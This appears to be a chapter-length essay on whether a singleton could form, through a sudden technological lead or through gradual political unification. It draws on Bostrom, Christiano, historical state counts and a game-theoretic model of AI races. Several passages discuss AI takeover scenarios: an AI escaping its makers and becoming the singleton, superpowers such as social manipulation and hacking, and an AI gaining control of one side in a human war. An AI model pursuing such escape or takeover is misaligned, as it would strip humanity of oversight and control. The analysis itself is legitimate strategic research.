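Internal coordination may be the most interesting of his reasons. Suppose 100 people could seize power together, and 60 of them plan to exclude the other 40. Nothing would then stop 35 of the 60 from excluding the other 25, and 20 of the 35 from excluding the other 15. Since nobody can be sure of ending up in the final group, all 100 have good reason to defend the existing rules. An American president who wanted to conquer the world in 1946 would have needed generals, soldiers and members of Congress to cooperate. Many of them might have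 wondered what would happen to them afterwards.

Bostrom points out that a single unified AI wouldn't have this problem, but that applies only if the AI takes power for itself. If a company or government uses an obedient AI to take over, its members still have to worry about who will give the orders once they have won. That worry might be stronger than it was in 1946, because an obedient AI would not refuse to take part in a coup, as soldiers can.

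Finally, whether a leading country would take over depends partly on how much harm that would do. Bostrom considers the harm from conquering the world by nuclear war almost unthinkable, even when only the United States had nuclear weapons. A country that could instantly and safely disarm all the others without hurting anyone would be much more tempted. It might even use an extremely effective propaganda campaign to persuade most people abroad to lay down their arms. If the aim was a fair and representative world government, Bostrom isn't sure there would be a convincing moral objection. One objection is that people who can't resist a campaign haven't really consented to its result.

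The difficulty and likely losses of a war with the Soviet Union may explain American restraint better than anything else on the list. In the online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant doubted that the United States could have won. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing vast territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and American bombers would have had to get past a fairly good Soviet air force. He thought that losing a few cities would only have given Stalin a reason to overrun the rest of Europe.

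If he was right, the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage, and its restraint is weak evidence of what a state with one would do. The monopoly is better evidence that being the only state with a new weapon is not enough for world domination.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to use its nuclear monopoly to create an international authority. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it would have given up the monopoly, and a United Nations agency would have taken control of uranium and thorium mining and of nuclear technology. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so one that broke the agreement couldn't have blocked its own punishment.

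According to Bostrom, Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies. A participant in *Superintelligence 8*, a later session of the reading group, found it striking that the Soviets refused before they had a bomb. Even when they were at their weakest relative to the United States, they preferred an arms race to an authority they couldn't control.

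Controlling nuclear technology wouldn't by itself have made the agency a singleton, because it couldn't have set taxes or allocated territory, and the great powers would have kept their ordinary armies. Bostrom also describes a stronger arrangement, in which a United Nations without vetoes held all nuclear weapons and had a mandate to do whatever was necessary to stop countries from building their own. That United Nations would have come much closer to being a singleton, because no country could have safely defied it in a war. But it would have passed the test of control only if it could also have used its weapons to settle other disputes.

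The failure of the Baruch Plan weakens the argument that a leader unwilling to conquer its rivals will find a peaceful way to form a singleton. A rival may refuse to join because it doubts the leader's good faith and expects to catch up soon. Stalin had good reason to expect this, since his scientists were only three years from testing a bomb. A rival in the situation in the last row of the table would have much less reason to refuse.

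### The wise-singleton sustainability threshold

Bostrom also defines a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", the level of capability a singleton would need to spread through space. A set of abilities exceeds this threshold if a patient system that took care to avoid existential risks could use them to colonize and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe, provided it faced no intelligent opposition.

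Below the threshold, a singleton might die out, for example because its population was too small, or it might be lucky and grow. Above it, a wise singleton would almost certainly keep gaining abilities, because it could develop the ones it lacked at its own pace. Bostrom's example is an agent with a machine that can assemble things molecule by molecule. The agent could build one probe that used the material it found to copy itself, and the copies could settle other stars. It could have each probe's software proofread several times, so that random errors almost never reached the next generation.

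*Superintelligence 8* says the threshold appears low and that our own intelligence is sufficient. If humanity were perfectly united, patient and careful, we might already be above it.

The threshold assumes that nobody opposes the singleton, whereas a project trying to form one would face billions of people who might want to stop it. A machine alone on an empty planet could take a thousand years to learn chemistry, but one with human enemies might have less than three. We therefore can't conclude from the threshold that a machine only slightly cleverer than us could take over the world.

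To win against such opposition, a machine would need what Bostrom calls superpowers. He lists six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8* explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if the machine is substantially better at it than the rest of civilization combined. A machine with one superpower might use it to get the others. For example, one that was good enough at AI research could design itself better social skills.

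The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that greater intelligence need not bring a matching increase in power. He argues that the large growth in brain size before humans appeared brought no spectacular gain in power, and that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, smarter but not correspondingly more powerful. A participant in the session added that modern children need years of education to become full members of society, and that culture, rather than a change in intelligence, explains most of what humans have gained in the last 20,000 years. These points make a sudden takeover by raw intelligence less likely, but AI systems can learn from our culture too, by reading what we have written, and can copy what they learn to other machines in moments.

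The session also discussed an AI that could only trade shares but did so well enough to acquire trillions of dollars. One participant worried about the power this would give its owners. Another replied that the world would shut down its stock markets and make people sign for their shares on paper rather than tolerate this. An advantage in one field may disappear if everyone else can change its rules, so a project would need an advantage that its opponents couldn't refuse to recognize.

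### How productive would one company have to be?

Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. In the reading group, he added that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Multiplying a billion dollars by 10,000 gives $10 trillion, about an eighth of world output in 2014.

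AI companies now spend far more. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital goods in 2025 and are forecast to spend roughly twice that in 2026, or about $150 billion each. If world output is roughly $120 trillion, one of these firms would need a 100-fold increase to produce an eighth of it and an 800-fold increase to match all of it. The 100-fold increase is a hundredth of Christiano's figure because the budget is so much larger.

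This comparison understates the difficulty of the task. Much of the money pays for buildings and computers that serve ordinary customers. If a fifth of a firm's spending went into a single project to build superintelligence, the project would need to become 500 times as productive to reach the same share. Wachter and Wachter also warn that the firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow along with their investment.

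The leader's rivals would also be improving. If one of the five firms became 100 times as productive and each of the others 50 times, the leader would produce about $15 trillion a year and the other four about $30 trillion between them. Together, the rivals could still outspend the leader.

Caleiro replied in the reading group that a project doesn't need most of the world's economy. It might need only enough to overpower certain armies, or it could steal faster than the world grew. Another participant pointed out that a few hundred Spaniards had conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others objected that the Spaniards had help from many local rebels and from diseases they had brought by accident. An AI might find allies too, by helping one side in a human war and gaining control over it.

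Christiano thought AI looked better suited to producing things than to war, which also takes large investments in people and equipment. He thought a company that dominated the economy was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to steal the world's. But he saw a danger if the value of resources changed abruptly. A company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent if the kind of research it specialized in suddenly mattered more than anything else. He didn't think this was very likely, and thought better communication could make it less likely.

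Christiano and Bostrom disagree less than this exchange may suggest. Christiano accepts that a very fast change in capabilities would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a change, he sees little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Rendall and colleagues write that the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. But even if AI does a large share of the programming, experiments that take weeks to run or a shortage of chips may hold up progress. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the slowest part becomes the limit. If programming takes half of a project's time, even making it instantaneous would at most double the speed of progress.

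Many researchers expect a large acceleration later. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks. The question covered only the speed of progress, not whether one power would control it. Rendall and colleagues also cite sceptics, who reply that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

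Several companies now spend similar amounts on AI, so no project commands most of the world's resources for it. This makes an immediate takeover by one company unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about the period after a crossover, because in the model above the leader is only 1.2 times as capable as its rival at that point. We would expect a close race today whether the takeoff was going to be gradual or sudden. If rivals took longer and longer to match each new system despite spending as much as the leader, that would be better evidence that a decisive lead was coming.

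### Why rivals might keep up

Hanson has long argued that no single project is likely to leave everyone else behind. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he said that progress usually comes from many small improvements by different people, who sell their work to one another and copy what succeeds. If AI develops like this, the whole economy could share in extremely fast growth, and a company would still have to trade with others to keep up.

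The history of technology gives Bostrom some support. He notes that China kept the secret of making silk for over two thousand years, even though only one traveller had to get silkworms out of the country to end it, and that Europeans took about a thousand years to master porcelain. Farming took thousands of years to spread, industry hundreds, and information technology only decades. But secrets are still possible. British government cryptographers knew two of the most important ideas in modern encryption several years before academics published them in 1976 and 1978.

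Bostrom adds that an AI might keep secrets better than a company can. Its parts would all share its goals, so it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. A leader could also get so far ahead that its rivals would no longer understand its discoveries, or would lack the equipment to use them.

*Against racing to AGI* questions whether any single improvement would be decisive. Suppose we number successive levels of AI capability. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, being first matters much less than being far ahead. The paper cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose work on earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that countries rarely turn them into military dominance quickly. Military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, which must be manufactured.

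The paper also cites Miles Brundage and Grace Werner's point that more computing power and data bring diminishing returns. Each advance at the frontier then costs more than the last, while followers can spend less by training their own models on a leading model's answers, a technique known as distillation.

Followers could also steal the model itself. According to *Against racing to AGI*, AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, where level 5 means withstanding the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. They are unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes. Rivals could also sabotage the leader.

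Stealing the leader's model helps a rival most when progress is slow. Suppose the rival needs two months to steal a model and get it running. If capability doubles every four months, the leader's newest model will then be only 1.4 times as capable as the stolen one. If capability doubles every two weeks, it will be 20 times as capable. The rival will have gained a great deal, including an AI that can help with the rival's research, but it may still be too far behind to defend itself. It will also need enough chips to run the stolen model on the leader's scale.

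Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote the paper, accept that an intelligence explosion could create such differences, but reply that it would also make humans more likely to lose control of their AI, so the leading country might not end up with the advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it isn't an argument against a singleton, because an AI that escaped from its makers and defeated everyone else would be the singleton's decision-making agency. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might put itself at the top of the international order.

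### Could a slow takeoff still have one winner?

Delaney expects that a small lead could grow rapidly once one group automates AI research, because chips and algorithms could still improve by many orders of magnitude. The leader could then interfere with its rivals' AI and build an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage, though this could take longer than a few weeks.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country could reach a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. It presents its conclusions as tentative and leaves aside whether other countries would intervene by force.

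The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it grew at 6 per cent a year while everyone else grew at 3 per cent, it would take about 115 years to reach 90 per cent of world output. At 30 per cent a year, it would take about 14 years. Ordinary differences in growth are therefore too small to make a country a singleton within a lifetime, but a country that automated most of its work well before others might become one.

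The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the last 25 years as a period of convergence, in which the richest countries grew more slowly than many developing ones. It predicts that AI will significantly boost American growth, but this would increase America's share of world output only if other countries benefited less.

Other countries might catch up by learning from the leader. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort. A reply, citing the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that people leak, spy and learn from one another at human speed. If China's technology and economy were advancing at 100 times the normal pace, ideas wouldn't spread to the United States 100 times faster.

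Suppose leaks always keep a rival one year behind the leader. At today's pace, the rival would lack one year of progress. If the leader sped up tenfold, the rival would lack what now takes a decade, roughly the gap between the air forces of 1935 and the jets and atomic bombs of 1945. If the leader sped up a hundredfold, the rival would lack what now takes a century, so it could be helpless even if the takeoff lasted for years.

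Kokotajlo's argument is strong for knowledge that people have to learn and factories they have to build. It is weaker for AI models, since a spy who copies the right files gets years of research at once. A rival's AI systems could also study the leader's products and publications much faster than people could. His conclusion is more likely to hold if the leader keeps its best models secret and its progress depends on machines and materials that others can't copy.

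Britain industrialized before its rivals and came to rule about a quarter of the world's land, but it never ruled the other great powers. Its lead took decades to build, so other countries had time to respond, and they copied its methods. A leader whose industry doubled every year would give its rivals much less time.

Christiano has made the disagreement easier to measure by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. He once put the chance of a fast takeoff, in which the one-year doubling comes first, at about 30 per cent, and the chance of the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expects at 10 to 20 per cent.

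We can estimate the chance that a sudden lead creates a singleton by starting with Christiano's 30 per cent chance of a fast takeoff, although the other figures here are only illustrations. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 60 per cent chance of giving somebody a decisive advantage and a slow one has a 15 per cent chance. The total chance of such an advantage is then 28.5 per cent. If two thirds of those who gained one would use it to form a singleton, the chance of a singleton arising this way would be 19 per cent.

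More than a third of that 19 per cent comes from slow takeoffs. Someone who thinks leaks and trade would nearly always let rivals keep up in a slow takeoff might lower the 15 per cent to 2, reducing the result to about 13 per cent. Someone convinced by Kokotajlo might raise it to 40, increasing the result to about 31 per cent. So people who agree on how fast takeoff will be can still reach estimates that differ by more than a factor of two, because they disagree about how quickly the followers will learn.

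## Estimating whether a singleton could form gradually

The world could come under a single agency without anyone first gaining a large lead. States could merge, give up their armies after a disaster, or let something stronger than any of them enforce a treaty. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is only that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, so it covers all these routes. He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it more likely true than not.

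Bostrom gives no date and no more exact probability. His main historical evidence is that political organization has long been growing in scale, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to today's regional alliances and international bodies. He cites *Nonzero* (1999), in which the journalist Robert Wright argues that people keep finding ways to gain by cooperating with larger numbers of others. Bostrom writes that the trend, if it continues, points to a singleton.

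### How fast the number of states has fallen

Several scholars have tried to measure this trend. In *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, the anthropologist Carneiro (1970) writes that people lived in independent bands or villages for two million years. Villages began to combine around 5000 BC, and the process then sped up. In a later study, he estimated that there were about 600,000 political units in 1000 BC and projected that only one would be left by about 2300.

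For the number of countries to fall from roughly 200 in the 1990s to one by 2300, it would have to halve every 40 years. That would be a sharp reversal, because the number has grown since 1945. The United Nations had 51 members then and has 193 now. Some of the newer members already existed as countries in 1945, but many came from the break-up of empires.

A simple count gives Nauru the same weight as China. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, uses an "effective number" of states that gives large ones more weight:

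*N* = *A*² / Σ*A*ᵢ²,

where *A*ᵢ is the area of each state and *A* is all the land outside Antarctica. If four states held 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land, the effective number would be 3, the same as for three equal states.

Taagepera took the areas from historical atlases covering 5,000 years. Where the maps showed no state, he assumed that people lived in much smaller groups. The effective number fell from perhaps a million before the first states to 24 in 1995, and the curve that fits best is

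*N* = 1300*e*^(−0.0019*t*),

where *t* is the year AD. On this curve the number halves about every 365 years and reaches one around the year 3800. The real values have been up to ten times higher or lower than the curve, so Taagepera considers a world state before 2600 highly unlikely. An equal error in the other direction would delay it until about 5000.

The table lists his dates alongside earlier forecasts he reports and a later one. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) combines the effective numbers with the size of the largest state.

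| Forecast | Basis | Date of a single state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll (1967) | Study of historical empires | Even chance by 2200 |
| Carneiro (1978) | Number of independent political units | 2300 |
| Marano (1973) | Area of the largest empire | 3500 |
| Taagepera, by area | Effective number of states | 3800 |
| Taagepera, by population | Effective number of states | 4300 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective numbers and the largest state, combined | 4600 |

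These dates span 2,400 years, although the forecasters all used much the same history. Naroll's forecast relied on an assumption that soon failed. He assumed that there would always be a state as large as the Soviet Union, and saw no reason to expect that country to break up. Taagepera and Nemčok warn that "projections are not predictions".

The direction of the trend is less controversial than its speed. *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (Peregrine, Ember and Ember, 2004) used 289 archaeological cases and also found that political integration had increased.

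### Why the trend might stop before one

The date depends heavily on the type of curve. Taagepera's formula drops below one after the year 3800, which is impossible, so it has to fail by then. In earlier work he fitted the size of the largest empire with a curve that flattens out as it approaches the world's total land area. It approaches that limit so slowly that he wouldn't expect a stable, nearly worldwide empire within 1,000 years.

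Recent history is also less encouraging than the 5,000-year average. By area, the effective number fell to its lowest, 9, in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, and rose to 24 by 1995. By population, it was already down to about 5 around AD 100. It returned to that level after 1800 and then climbed to 15. Taagepera regards decolonization as a small kink in the area curve, since countries like the United States and Brazil are compact and unlikely to break up. But the population figure has not had a lasting decline in 1,900 years.

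Record-breaking empires often grew by taking over deserts, steppe and tundra where few people lived. States have now claimed nearly all such land, so to grow further, a state has to take territory from other states or get their consent.

Large states haven't become more durable either. Taagepera finds that for five millennia they have typically stayed above half their greatest size for about 130 years. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* describes a cycle in which one large power rises and then declines, with an occasional upward sweep to a new record size. If the next sweep produced a world empire but ended like the others, that empire might be unable to prevent new rivals from arising, in which case it would fail the test of persistence.

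Area is also a poor measure of uniqueness. If one state had 99 per cent of the land and another had 1 per cent, the effective number would be 1.02, but the small state could still have enough nuclear weapons to defy the large one.

The last merger may also differ in kind from all the earlier ones. The textbook *Sociocultural Systems* explains that Carneiro rejected the idea that villages formed states voluntarily, because independent units don't give up their sovereignty unless something outside forces them to. *Political Integration without Warfare* (2012) agrees that conquest or the threat of it is the usual cause, but adds that communities sometimes unite because a neighbouring government threatens to subjugate them. The world as a whole has no neighbour, so its last few powers would have to unite through conquest, which nuclear weapons make extremely dangerous, or because they feared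 something other than a foreign state.

### Is a world state inevitable?

In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt offers an explanation for the trend and a forecast. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. It wouldn't need a president or a single army. National armies could remain if a common procedure made binding decisions about how to use them. Wendt thinks a completed European Union extended to the whole planet would qualify. It would also pass the test of uniqueness if its members really couldn't use force independently.

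Wendt starts with arms races. States with nobody else to protect them try to get better weapons than their neighbours, so war becomes more destructive and small states become less able to keep their people safe. He accepts that this isn't enough to produce a world state. Nuclear powers may prefer deterring one another to giving up sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. Even if they would all be safer under a common authority, states may not trust one another enough to submit first.

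He therefore adds a second force, the desire for recognition. People and groups want others to accept that they have a legitimate standing, and they struggle against orders that deny them this. Wendt argues that the struggle gradually widens people's sense of who "we" are. In his account, a system of states becomes a society of states, then a world society, then a system of collective security, and finally a world state. He thinks none of the earlier stages can be stable, because a great power could always turn to violence without being accountable to anyone.

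Wendt's argument is weakest where it infers inevitability from instability. An unstable arrangement can collapse into something worse, recover, and collapse again without ever leading to a world state. Sovereign countries that treat one another as equals might also satisfy the desire for recognition. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replied that a world state isn't inevitable and objected to how Wendt treats human agency.

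Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, and puts a question mark after the figure. Another version of *Why a World State Is Inevitable* gives "within 100 years". Taagepera's curve makes a world state that early very unlikely, but Wendt says his argument doesn't depend on the guess.

*Global State Formation in the 21st Century* (Shaw, 2015) describes a conglomerate of Western states, led by the United States, that largely dominates international institutions. Shaw calls it an incipient global state, though a highly contradictory one. Russia and China can defy it, so it isn't a singleton.

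### Catastrophe and the vulnerable world

Bostrom thinks that support for a singleton could grow gradually if coordination problems became more pressing, and that a catastrophe could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. But neither could have overruled a determined great power, because the League had no army of its own and the great powers were reluctant to lend it theirs, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions.

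The public mood after a catastrophe may not last. After 1945, fear of the atomic bomb made world government popular, and in 1949 six American states applied for a constitutional convention that would let the country join a world federation. By the early 1950s the Cold War had set in and the movement had faded.

A new danger might be harder to forget. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom imagines physicists in the 1930s discovering how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Any student could then have destroyed a city, and trying to keep the method secret would have been hopeless.

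Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

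Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction and couldn't be deterred, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to stop them, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officials to suspicious activity. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

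Policing individuals would do little to restrain governments. If a new weapon gave a large advantage to whoever struck first, states might use it even though they would all prefer that nobody did. Some authority would have to stop them. It would also have to make every country monitor its own citizens, since a single country that refused could shelter an attacker who killed billions.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, we may need strong global governance, but we won't necessarily get it. Governments might act after a few cities were destroyed, but a danger that gave no warning might destroy civilization before they did. The authority he describes would only have to solve the most dangerous coordination problems, but it would still need enough power to overrule any state, as would Caleiro's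 singleton, which would only stop evolutionary pressure.

### Technologies that help and hinder

Bostrom expects better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, communications and AI to make a singleton easier to form. Lie detection, for example, could help leaders check whether their rivals meant to keep a treaty. He expects cryptography to hinder singletons that depend on strong central control, especially as more of life moves online.

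The effects could also go the other way. Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the bloodiest wars between states have relied on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Surveillance that made each great power more secure at home might therefore leave the world with a few very strong rivals. Some cryptographic methods let an inspector check a claim without learning the secret behind it, which could make a treaty easier to accept.

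### Unification among advanced powers

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a world that is still multipolar after machine intelligence arrives. A second technological leap could later give one power a decisive strategic advantage, but he also discusses how a singleton could form more gradually, through economies of scale or a treaty.

Human organizations become harder to run as they grow, because employees have their own interests and managers have to supervise them. Large groups of identical minds devoted to a common goal could avoid much of this difficulty. Suppose a large organization produces 20 per cent more per worker than a person working alone, but each layer of management wastes 5 per cent of output. With four layers, the organization would produce less per worker than a person working alone. If loyal copies cut the waste to half a per cent per layer, the advantage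 would last for 36 layers. With ten subordinates to each manager, ten layers would be enough for ten billion workers.

This could make very large firms and states efficient and remove some of the internal quarrels that have broken up empires. But copies loyal to one state would have no reason to be loyal to another. If two states each filled their armies with copies of a trusted soldier, both might become almost impossible to overthrow, and the trend toward a singleton would stop with two states remaining.

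Advanced powers could gain a great deal from a treaty that prevented war and divided the resources of space. If they understood AI well enough, they could jointly build a machine whose only goal was to enforce the treaty. Once that machine was stronger than any of them, they would have formed a singleton by agreement. They would first have to agree on the terms, and each might hold out for a larger share. Each would also have to be sure that the machine had not been secretly designed to favor a rival.

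### When would rivals agree to pause?

A moratorium on superintelligence would be a much smaller step. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use game theory to ask when a moratorium would be in the interest of two rival states. They challenge the common view that each state will always do better by racing.

In their model, each state either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, in which case both states lose *C*. Racing improves a state's chance of winning. If two equal states both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82 per cent when the outcome is fairly predictable (σ = 0.1, where a larger σ means more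 uncertainty).

Let *P* be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, *s* = 0.85 the chance that racing stays safe, and *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. If the other state pauses, a state does best to pause too when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*^(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

If the other state races, it does best to pause only when

*C* ≥ *sW*(*e*^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

The table applies these formulas to two equal states.

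| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), σ = 0.1 | *C* at least 1.6 | *C* at least 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), σ = 0.2 | *C* at least 0.8 | *C* at least 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | *C* at least 0.8 | *C* at least 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues call the possible situations "worlds". In the first row, the world is Preemption if *C* is below 1.6, and both states race. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the world is Trust, and each state will pause if it expects the other to, but will race if it doesn't. If *C* is above 8.9, the world is Safe Harmony, and each state pauses whatever the other does.

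The fourth world, Subversion, arises only if one state is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader will then pause regardless of what its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and has little to gain by taking risks. The laggard will race either way, because racing is its best chance of catching up.

The authors argue that governments are moving towards a pause because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, American polls and the new AI safety institutes. This is good evidence of growing concern, but we can't infer from it whether any government's *C* is nearer 1 or 9. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

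They acknowledge that their model has only two states, which choose once and know how far ahead or behind they are. It leaves out domestic politics and the possibility that the loser goes on to build its own superintelligence. They expect a pause to be less likely to hold with more states. Another limitation is that one state always wins in the formulas, even if both pause. The "moratorium" is therefore closer to a slow, perfectly safe race than to a ban, and the model can't be used to predict whether states would accept never building superintelligence.

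A pause wouldn't need a singleton in Safe Harmony, because each state would want to pause anyway. In Trust, inspectors might be enough to reassure both sides. Preemption and Subversion are the only worlds in which an authority would have to force at least one state to stop, and they are also the worlds in which a state has the least reason to accept one.

### The AI arrangements of 2026

No international arrangement on AI in 2026 is close to being a singleton. The US–China dialogue lets the two governments talk, but it fails the test of agency because it can't make a decision that binds them both when they disagree. The network of AI safety institutes that eleven countries and the European Union agreed to form in 2024 could share research and warnings, but it couldn't stop a government from training a dangerous model.

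The proposals for companies and countries to coordinate the pace of AI development would involve something closer to control. But without enforcement, a developer could ignore them unless its own government intervened, and no higher authority could make a government comply. To pass the tests, a pacing agreement would need inspectors with access to every large data centre, a body that could settle disputes, and the means to shut down a project in a great power that refused to comply. It would also have to survive changes of government in its most powerful members.

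### Why no reliable probability follows

Because the singleton hypothesis says "eventually", even a small chance of unification could add up to a large one. Suppose that in each century there is a chance *u* that a singleton forms and a chance *f* that something rules it out for good, such as extinction or the spread of independent colonies too far apart to unite. If both stay constant, the chance that a singleton ever forms is

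*u* / (*u* + *f*).

This is 67 per cent if *u* is 2 per cent and *f* is 1 per cent, and 33 per cent if the two figures are swapped. In this simplified model, Bostrom's view amounts to the claim that *u* is larger than *f*.

Nobody can measure either number. The data behind the long-run trend cover thousands of years, but they come from one planet and include no case of a world's last few powers uniting. The main precedents for the catastrophe route are the League of Nations and the United Nations, and both fell far short of a singleton. The vulnerable world argument depends on inventions that may not exist, and the hopes for unification after a multipolar transition depend on theories about minds that nobody has built. The moratorium model depends on how much governments fear losing control of AI, and even a successful pause could leave two independent powers in place.

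One also cannot simply add up the chances of the different routes. Better surveillance could help a treaty succeed or help rival regimes entrench themselves, and a war could persuade the survivors to unite or kill everyone. Bostrom's "more likely true than not" is a reasonable personal judgement, but someone who expects space settlement before political unification could just as reasonably put the odds well below a half.
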